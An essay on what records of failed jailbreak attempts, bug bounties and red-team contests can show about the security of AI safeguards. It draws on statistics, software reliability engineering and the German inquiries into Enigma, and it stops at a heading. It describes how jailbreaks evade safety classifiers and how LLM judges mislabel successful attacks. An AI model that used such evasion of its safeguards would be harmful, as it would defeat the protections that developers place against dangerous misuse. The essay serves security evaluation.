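# What a record of failed attacks can and cannot show about AI system security

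## What a record of failed attacks contains and leaves out

AI companies often support security claims by counting failed attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a typical example, describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, invited outsiders to break a new set of safeguards. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. They had to find a single method that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions in detail, and nobody did. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic cited a public contest with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of effort. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the contest produced two narrow successes and no broad one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise cited its internal and external testing as a reason for calling its GPT-6 Astra model more robust than the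 previous one.

Claims like these rest on an attack record, which is a log of attempts against a system and the outcome the defender assigned to each. The attackers in these three cases were looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of blocked tasks, as if the safeguards were absent, while a task-specific one works on little beyond a particular task. The safeguards in Anthropic's two-month test were safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. An intrusion is a different kind of attack, in which someone enters a computer system without permission, for instance to copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

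A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to test it, and may consist of people, programs or both. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a working attack. Anthropic combined the two in a two-month test in 2024, which it reported in February 2025, with a top reward of $15,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later round that paid up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. Criminals and foreign intelligence services attack without permission and don't report their attempts, so the record includes those attempts only if the defender's monitoring detects them.

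Developers also run automated attacks and publish an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaking prompts and found that 86% succeeded against a model without classifiers and 4.4% against a model with them. OpenAI reported that, in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These rates apply only to the prompts tested. A determined opponent will use an adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted for the particular defence, and will choose each attempt after seeing how the last one failed. Anthropic's prompts included some aimed at classifiers, but a fixed set of prompts doesn't change after failed attempts.

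### Five explanations of a clean record

A record with no success in it can come about in five ways, and several of them may operate together.

The attacks may have failed because the safeguards stopped skilled people who tried hard. Developers want the record to show this, and it is more credible when the same attacks succeed without the safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers cut the share of its prompts that got through from 86% to 4.4%, and weak attacks cannot explain that drop.

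A record of failed attacks may leave out capable attackers who chose not to try. The legal scholar Peter Swire, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compared one kind of defence to a high wall, whose strength attackers can judge from a distance before deciding whether an attempt is worthwhile. Those who decide against it add nothing to the record and leave the defence untested. A bounty also affects who attacks, because it attracts people who find the prize worth weeks of work and accept the organiser's rules.

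An attacker may have a working attack but choose not to use or reveal it for now, which makes it a withheld capability. The attacker may expect, for example, that the defender will fix the flaw after the first use. While the attacker waits, the record looks the same as it would if the attack did not exist.

Some attacks succeed without the defender's knowledge. A jailbreak that gets past a safety classifier has evaded the tool most likely to flag it, and the harmful answer is then mixed in with a great many ordinary conversations. Anthropic runs offline monitoring alongside its classifiers, which gives it another chance to notice such attacks.

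A defender may also see a successful attack and log it as a failure. With AI models, this mislabeling is a large part of the problem.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The outcome of an intrusion is often plain, since the attacker either read the file or did not, but deciding whether a jailbreak worked requires judging a piece of text. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulties of making that judgement. What counts as harmful is partly subjective, and researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A strong attack can also cause errors in the judge as well as the model under test, so that a successful attack is recorded as a failure. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge,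 both miss the same kinds of harmful answers, and the defence can score almost perfectly while letting them through.

Anthropic faced the labelling problem in February 2025, when it put an updated version of its classifiers online for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak, one was borderline, and two did not meet the contest's criteria. The week therefore had one, two or four successes, depending on the rule, and a five-day contest would have had none.

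The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, and Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun. In most of these cases the participants ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the entries of the two people who had stopped one question short. A claim that something never happened is unusually sensitive even to small error rates, because one wrong entry can reverse it.

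Checking the labels afterwards helps only with the errors that the check covers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models reviewed every apparent success and decided by majority vote. This review removes false successes from the record but cannot recover real successes that the first pass marked as failures.

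The count also depends on definitions. In a 2026 draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic scores a finding on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a running attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The scale labels a finding "informational" if it adds nothing to existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would count as serious, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner now detects the flaw, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both cases. The scale suits a developer who must decide what to repair first, but a record kept under it is shorter than a list of every time the safeguards failed.

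Conventional software has similar disputes. Li-Yates, an independent researcher, sent 95 reports to Google's bug bounty for Android and Google devices. *justafewbugs* (Li-Yates, 2026) describes eight flaws that Google closed as duplicates or as "not a vulnerability" and later fixed in the code it shipped. This is one party's account, and someone else may have reported the flaws closed as duplicates first. Still, it suggests that counting only accepted reports will undercount working attacks.

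### How far silence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability, and its simplest form uses odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a chance of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for an attack record is the probability of the record if an attacker can break the system, divided by its probability if no attacker can. Barring false alarms, an unbreakable system always produces a clean record, so the denominator is 1. The ratio is then the probability that a breakable system would have produced the same clean record. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence of security, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence.

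If finding a break would raise the probability that a system is breakable, then failing to find one must lower it. As an essay on the website Read the Sequences explains, this is because the original probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result. The drop may be tiny, depending on how likely the evidence was to turn up. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong as a general rule. The geologist Dugald Bell, whom a colleague credited with the saying in 1895, argued from absence himself two years later. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered parts of Britain and that drifting ice had dropped foreign boulders there. Bell replied that the sea would have left traces all over the country, and that their absence was evidence against the theory. A missing fossil is much weaker evidence that an animal was absent,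 because few animals leave fossils.

Bell relied on a condition that philosophers call epistemic coverage. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* adopts the idea from Sanford Goldberg. Roughly, people have coverage when, for most facts of the relevant kind, their source gives them the evidence if and only if the fact is true. A defender has it when nearly every successful attack would appear in the log as a success. The philosopher Matthew Brewer offers a further defense of arguments from absence, that they help researchers investigate the auxiliary hypotheses behind the argument. For an attack record, these concern who attacked, whether they would have used what they had, and whether anyone would have noticed.

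An example with invented numbers shows how much these assumptions matter. A defender thinks there is a 30% chance that an opponent holds a working attack, which is a narrower claim than that such an attack exists. Four quiet periods then pass. If an opponent with an attack has a 50% chance of revealing it in each period, the chance of four quiet periods is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. An opponent without an attack is certain to be quiet, so the likelihood ratio is 1/16. The odds fall from 3/7 to 3/112, and the chance falls from 30% to 2.6%.

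| How often a holder reveals the attack | Likelihood ratio after four quiet periods | Chance that the opponent holds an attack | Quiet periods needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In half of all periods | 0.0625 | 2.6% | 4 |
| In a tenth of all periods | 0.656 | 22% | 20 |
| Never | 1 | 30% | No number is enough |

"Reveal" means that the holder uses the attack, the defender notices, and someone correctly labels it a success. Suppose a holder attacks successfully in half of all periods, but the defender notices only a quarter of the successes and labels four-fifths of those correctly. The chance of a reveal in each period is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or one in ten. With monitoring this poor, the probability that such an active opponent exists is 22%, instead of the 2.6% it would have been with good monitoring.

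In practice the defender does not know which row of the table applies. If each row is equally likely to describe a holder, four quiet periods lower the 30% only to about 20%. More quiet periods can never lower it below 12.5%, because they can only rule out opponents who would eventually show themselves.

### Herley's asymmetry

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a more general argument that assumes nothing about a particular opponent. He argued that observation can show that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure. Herley considers the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. One successful attack proves that a system is outside this set, but no period without incident, however long, proves that it is inside, because an attack could still succeed later.

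Nobody can refute the claim that some measure is necessary for security, because that would require showing that a system is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this does not refute the claim that someone will guess such a password. Defensive measures therefore pile up, because new attacks give people reasons to add them and no observation can show that one is unnecessary.

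Applied to AI safeguards, the argument implies that no number of testing hours can establish that a system is secure, and that a clean record alone cannot show that the classifiers were necessary. A single universal jailbreak, however, is enough to refute the claim that a set of safeguards stops all of them, and participants in February 2025 produced one within a week. Herley also allows that a claim becomes testable once it includes the conditions and a time interval. One example is "None of these 183 people will find a universal jailbreak in two months for a prize of $15,000," which the test could have refuted but did not.

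So the record lowers the probability of attacks that similar people, with the same time and reward, would have found and submitted. Statisticians can use a run of trials in which the system never failed to put an upper bound on its failure rate, provided that future attempts resemble the trials. The record is much weaker evidence against an attack that takes a specialist team a year, or one whose finder values the method at more than $15,000. Rare attacks are also hard to rule out. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a defender would probably have to watch millions of users for several years to see whether a countermeasure makes a difference. Rando and colleagues point out that companies also update closed models without announcing it. Hours spent attacking an old version are evidence about the current one only to the extent that the two are alike. Herley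 still calls probabilities very useful in practice where one can assume realistic limits on attackers' abilities, knowledge and costs.

The other half of the asymmetry is that observation can show a system to be insecure. This assumes, as Herley says explicitly, that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, but they may disagree about whether a jailbreak has produced one. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have got past the safeguards of Fable 5. Eduard Kovacs reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available in public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging whether its own safeguards had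 failed.

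## What failure-free testing of critical software can prove

Engineers who build flight controls and reactor shutdown systems had to judge software by its clean record long before AI developers did. Their problem is simpler in one respect, because nobody is trying to make the software fail. The faults are in the program from the start, and it fails when it happens to receive an input that triggers one. As long as those inputs arrive at random, engineers can use probability theory to get definite answers about what a run without failures shows.

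### The rule of three

Suppose that every attempt against a system succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set its probability to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

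The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper confidence bound. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a run this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the shortcut to doctors as the "rule of three" in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

After 1,000 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 successes in a million attempts. *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* (Iwasaki and Yoshida, 2005) describes the rule as a reminder that if none of n patients has had a reaction, three of the next n quite possibly could. In the 1990s, several surgical teams reported keyhole operations with no serious complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*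 (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, such an injury could still have occurred in up to 4 of every 1,000 operations, or up to 12 of every 100.

Applying the rule requires choosing whether to count people, hours or prompts. In Anthropic's first test of its classifiers, 183 people tried to find a universal jailbreak and none did. Counting people, the rule gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the success rate among similar participants. In the week-long public test that followed, one or two of 339 participants (0.3% or 0.6%) succeeded, depending on whether a borderline case is counted. The classifiers and the questions had changed, so the second test did not repeat the first. Even so, the first result was compatible with a success rate high enough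 to produce a break within a week.

The bound is the highest failure rate that is plausible given the record, and the most likely rate may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. Doctors know that the old agent causes such a reaction in 0.15% of patients. If they start from a belief centred on that figure, the upper 95% limit after the 167 patients is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound, mostly because of what they knew beforehand. The starting belief matters even for someone who starts with no information, because statisticians have several standard ways to represent ignorance, and these give very different answers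 when the data contain no events.

A cautiously high estimate of one rate can also make people underestimate another risk. The daughter of one of the three authors was the first newborn to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three figure for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using the authors' best estimate. A defender whose monitor has never raised a false alarm could make the same mistake by assuming a cautiously high false-alarm rate and then dismissing the first real alarm.

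### An even chance of another clean run

Flight software runs continuously, so engineers count failure-free hours instead of attempts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after t₀ hours of testing with no failure. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, so that the software survives a further t hours with probability e^(−λt). Their observer knows almost nothing at the start and treats every value of λ as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then gives each rate a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), because high rates make the clean test unlikely. Averaging the survival probability over those weights gives:

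chance of surviving a further t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the only evidence about a piece of software is that it has run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running for that long again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 100 is 91%, of another 1,000 is 50%, of another 9,000 is 10%, and of another million is about 0.1%. A regulator who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, and has no other evidence, would first need to see the software run for a billion hours without failing.

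Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting belief is unrealistic, since engineers always know something about how a program was developed. They therefore reversed the calculation and asked what an engineer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that the software has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In both of their examples, the engineer must hold nearly all of that confidence before the test begins. One requires a starting belief of 45.8% that the software will last that long, and the other requires 49.9%.

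That confidence must come from another source, and they examined the usual ones. One is the development method's record. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the observer started with no knowledge of its success rate, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has one chance in twelve of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted measure of such resemblance. Mathematical proof gives stronger support, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the world in which the program runs.

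Combining a good development record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but by their estimate still far less than aircraft require.

### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

The most often quoted target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion operating hours. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

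In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculate how long it would take to test a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment. One failure would also be too few for a precise estimate.

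Systems that seldom act need less testing because they have fewer inputs to handle correctly. In the same calculation, a system that receives one input a month, and that testers can exercise in a tenth of a second per input, needs only 16 days of testing. Butler and Finelli doubted that many real-time systems would be like this, but some critical software comes closer, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. Under British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini, no one could assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence, which is a large but feasible test. Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory was more optimistic, arguing in *The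 Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every one.

Fixing the faults that testing finds makes software more reliable, but slowly. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed bugs one by one. Extending the trend, they estimated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough for an aircraft, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

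Littlewood and Strigini report the same diminishing returns for a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing reveals the common faults early, so the faults that remain are rare ones. In data that IBM's Edward Adams published in 1984 on several large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

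Robert Brady, Ross Anderson and Robin Ball modelled this pattern mathematically in *Murphy's Law, the Fitness of Evolving Species, and the Limits of Software Reliability* (1999). In a simplified version of their reasoning, a fault that causes failures at rate λ survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−λt). If it survives, it adds λ to the failure rate, so its expected contribution is λe^(−λt). This is small for common faults, which testers have almost certainly removed, and for very rare ones, which seldom cause failures. It is greatest when λ = 1/t, for faults that appear about once in the time already spent on testing. If a large program contains faults of every degree of rarity, its total failure rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, so halving the rate takes as much further testing as all the testing done so far. Engineers who want a mean time to failure of a million hours should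 therefore expect to test for roughly a million hours, which agrees with what Littlewood and Strigini found by a different method.

Aviation authorities responded by not requiring the number. The industry's software standard, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, set no numerical limit on errors remaining after verification, because no available method gave trustworthy enough results. The standard required good practice and documentation instead. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner to depend on digital flight controls, on that kind of evidence. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, the authority's head of avionics, admitting that it could not establish "to a fully verifiable level" that the aircraft's software had no errors. The authority may have been right to certify the aircraft, but its confidence did not come from failure-free testing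 alone.

### Why a thousand attempts may count as thirty-nine

All the calculations so far treat attempts as independent, but attempts on an AI system rarely are. One person may try fifty variations on the same idea, or a program may generate fifty prompts from one template. If the underlying idea is hopeless, all fifty fail, and the last forty-nine failures add little evidence beyond the first.

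Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n attempts fall into equal groups of size m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts in the same group, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 attempts fall into 20 groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The attempts then provide as much information as about 39 independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 0.3% to about 7%.

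| Correlation within groups of 50 | Effective number of attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 290 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

The 7% comes from treating each group as one attack method tried fifty times, and assuming that a method either never works or works about half the time. Fifty tries would almost certainly expose a working method, so a record with no successes shows that none of the 20 methods works. By the exact form of the rule of three, up to 14% of all such methods could still work. Each of those would succeed on about half of its attempts, so up to 7% of attempts overall could succeed.

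The correction is approximate because statisticians derived it for the precision of an average, not for records with no successes. If many methods work only occasionally, the tester learns more from fifty tries at each. If success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates that vary between groups, the same correlation of 0.5 gives a bound of about 3%.

Testers also cannot estimate the correlation from a record with no successes. Every group of attacks in it has the same result, so a thousand independent failures look the same as twenty failures each repeated fifty times. They have to get the correlation from other evidence, such as earlier tests in which some attacks worked.

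Such tests suggest that success is heavily concentrated among certain attackers. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest in September 2025 in which 217 active teams attacked AI systems through 11 challenges. Of the 124 teams that solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved the final one. Of the other 93 teams, 46 tried the final challenge and one solved it. The grouping exaggerates the contrast a little, because the final challenge counts towards the ten. Even so, a defender who had recruited only those 46 teams would have seen 45 of them fail, although more than half of the stronger teams could break the same defence. More attempts by similar teams would not have corrected the impression that the defence was strong.

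Layers of defence can depend on each other in the same way. Engineers once hoped to reach extreme reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on the output. If two versions each fail on one in 10,000 inputs, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one in 100 million. The experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review found some improvement, but much less than independence would give. Different programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard to handle, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too. An AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards makes the same assumption of independence, which those experiments contradicted.

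### Estimating what has not turned up yet

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing has happened. A log usually holds more than that, and one way to use the rest goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953, in terms of a naturalist who catches animals and wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet in the collection. The Good–Turing estimate is:

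chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

An observation in the log would have been new to someone who had seen only the others if and only if its type occurs exactly once. The share of such observations is therefore a fair estimate of how often the next observation will be of a type not seen before. If 1,000 test runs show 60 kinds of behaviour, and five of these appeared only once, the next run has about a 0.5% chance of showing a new kind.

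The estimate fails on a clean record if it counts only successful attacks, because with no successes it gives a chance of zero. Marcel Böhme addressed this problem in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), a study of fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it crash. He counted as a species any behaviour the tester can tell apart, such as a path through the code, whether or not it involves an error. A fuzzing campaign without a crash still discovers many species. If every undiscovered flaw would appear as a new behaviour, the chance that the next input reveals a flaw is no greater than the chance that it reveals any new behaviour. The tester can estimate this upper bound from the log, and it falls as new behaviours become rarer.

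The condition in that argument is easier to meet for ordinary software than for a language model, because a tool can count a program's branches, while a model's answers have no such natural unit. A harmful answer may also be hard for the person or tool sorting answers into types to distinguish from a harmless one.

The estimate also assumes that all inputs come from one fixed source, but widely used fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build further inputs from it. Their chance of finding a given error therefore rises as the campaign proceeds. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz showed that the older estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusted those estimators might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. The researchers devised estimators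 that account for this change, which they could do because they knew how a fuzzer chooses its next input. A defender doesn't know this about a human attacker.

### Forecasting from near misses

Repeating a prompt to a language model can also show how often it produces a harmful answer, which ordinary logs don't record. The same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A log entry reading "failed" doesn't distinguish such a prompt from one that never works, although the first is far more worrying. If 10,000 prompts each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is practically certain, but a test of 100 such prompts would produce none about nine times in ten.

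Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this fact. The difficulty they wanted to address is one of scale, since developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to handle billions a day. Their method has three steps:

1. For each test query, measure the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, either from the probabilities the model computes for its own words or by sampling many answers.
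2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and plot them, on a suitably transformed scale, against how rare queries that dangerous are in the test set.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to the rarer and more dangerous queries that a larger deployment would include.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts this straight line for the upper tail of many distributions. In terms of the original probabilities p, −log p for the most dangerous query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries works with a probability of about 0.01%, and the worst of 1,000 with about 0.25%. Neither result alone would reveal much about the risk at larger scales, but the line through both predicts about 2% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 8% for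 the worst of 100,000, and 19% for the worst of a million.

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared them with the much larger remainder. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes and models, the forecast for the single most dangerous query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than to the most dangerous ones.

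Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. This takes little compute, but it is only a stand-in for useful help. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether at least one query would work more than half the time.

The method can give a warning from failed attacks alone, before any attack succeeds, and it can show that two equally clean records deserve different degrees of trust. But it needs access that outsiders usually lack, and the researchers could check its extrapolations only up to about a thousandfold. Extrapolating from a thousand queries to a billion goes a thousand times further, into a range where nobody has compared the predictions with actual results.

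### Attackers who do not draw at random

Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who do not adapt, and drew the test and "deployment" queries from the same source. They acknowledge that they did not study a change in the kind of query. Every method in this section also assumes that future inputs resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. They add that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to use a reliability figure from one environment to calculate the figure for another.

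The assumption that test conditions match real use is often reasonable for aircraft. Engineers can record the conditions of real flights and test under the same ones, and the weather does not depend on the software's weaknesses. Attackers, however, look for the inputs that a system handles worst. Suppose that one prompt in a million gets past a safeguard. If testers draw a thousand prompts at random, there is a 99.9% chance that none will succeed, and they can then correctly conclude from the rule of three that fewer than 0.3% of such prompts succeed. But an attacker who finds the prompt that works will use it every time, and can give it to others. Their success rate will be 100%, which the bound does not rule out because it applies only to randomly drawn prompts.

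A defender who tests far more than an attacker can still miss the flaw the attacker finds. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives an example like this one. A large system contains a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours expects to find about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds and repairs about 10,000. That is only 1% of the flaws, so there is roughly a 99% chance that the attacker's flaw is still there. The attacker succeeds without searching more cleverly than the defender, because one flaw is enough. An attacker who learns from each failure, or who knows where defenders seldom look, will do better.

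An opponent can also affect what enters the record. *Missing data as data* applies the rule of three to a city where nearly everyone reports that they have not been burgled, on the condition that the reports are truthful. Random faults meet that condition because a fault that has triggered once can't choose to stay hidden the next time. An attacker with a working method may have good reason to withhold it, and the failed attacks in the log may then come only from people who had no better method.

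## How German investigators cleared the Enigma cipher

During the Second World War, Britain and its allies had a working attack on Enigma, a portable machine that the German armed forces used to encipher radio messages. They used the attack for years and kept the Germans from recognising it. When an Enigma operator pressed a letter, current passed through a plugboard and a row of wired wheels called rotors, and a lamp showed the substitute letter. The rotors turned as the operator typed, so the substitution kept changing. To read the message, the recipient needed the same kind of machine and the same settings, known as the key.

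Polish mathematicians reconstructed Enigma's wiring in the 1930s and passed their methods to Britain and France as war approached. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park then used electromechanical machines called bombes to search for its settings. R. A. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* reports that they worked on more than 100,000 messages in March 1944, not counting naval ones, and found the keys for over half. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra.

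German officers investigated their ciphers many times. Ratcliff writes that they certified the ciphers as secure every time, although a naval study in 1944 reached a different conclusion.

### Five years of inquiries

The first inquiry had better evidence than most of the later ones. After the conquest of Poland in 1939, German army cryptanalysts found Polish documents containing decrypted German messages. According to Joseph Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly secret history released by the US National Security Agency, they learned from captured papers that two mathematics students from Poznań had received exceptionally large salaries. Polish prisoners confirmed that their service had read Enigma, but they were too senior to know the details. The Germans never questioned the young mathematicians who did know.

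Army specialists then studied the machine and found a weakness. Operators began each message by sending its individual setting enciphered twice, and in some cases an outsider could use the repetition to recover the key. The specialists doubted that the Poles had done this, because it required either a special machine or a long run on punched-card equipment, but the Poles had built special machines. Early in 1940 the Germans changed the procedure and increased the number of plugboard cables from six to ten. They reasoned that the decrypts could have come from careless operators who had enciphered several messages with the same settings, and they did not investigate further.

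The navy had its own doubts in 1941. In August the British captured a U-boat, U-570, and in September a British submarine appeared in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where three U-boats were meeting. The British had read a message about the meeting. Vice Admiral Erhard Maertens, who headed the navy's communications service, attributed the suspicious losses of that period to direction finding, which locates a U-boat by taking bearings on its transmissions. *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan 1985) describes a review that found no problems. German officers accepted that the enemy had captured machines and lists of keys, but they assumed that these would let the enemy read messages only until the keys expired.

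The navy strengthened the machine anyway, giving its Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth rotor in February 1942. Bletchley Park could not read their messages again until December. The new rotor stayed still during a message but had 26 possible positions, which multiplied the work of bombes built for three rotors. In one position, the machine worked like the old model so that U-boats could still communicate with stations using three-rotor machines. *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), a secret US Navy study since published by Crypto Cellar Research, explains that this compatibility let codebreakers work out the new rotor's wiring before anyone captured one. In October, two British sailors drowned while taking cipher documents from the sinking U-559, and those documents helped Bletchley Park read the U-boats' messages again.

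Allied shipping losses in 1942 were the heaviest of the war, but the fourth rotor was only one cause. U-boats were also attacking ships off the poorly defended American coast, and German codebreakers had begun to read Allied convoy messages. These other causes made it hard for the German staff to tell from their better results that the new rotor had stopped the Allies from reading their messages.

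Doubts returned early in 1943. Maertens again judged the ciphers secure, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, the commander of the navy, agreed. Dönitz thought that the enemy was finding U-boats mainly by radar, and his war diary, quoted by the military history website Weapons and Warfare, excepted only "two or three doubtful cases". His suspicion was reasonable, because British aircraft had begun to use a short-wavelength radar that the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect.

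Radar was a less convincing explanation for what happened that summer. The naval staff found that Allied forces had visited every U-boat meeting place at sea between 3 and 11 August, a marked change from the preceding period. In the same month, an agent in the US Navy Department, whom German military intelligence considered its best in Washington, reported that the Allies were reading orders to U-boats. Yet *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, says that little action followed. The naval command later conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat ciphers for a short time in 1943, but believed this was possible only with captured or betrayed material.

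In 1944 the German navy finally assigned a lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security. Within a few months he showed that 50 letters of correctly guessed text were enough to recover a key. His superiors decorated him and ordered new rotors, but the order came too late to make a difference.

### Cover stories and restraint

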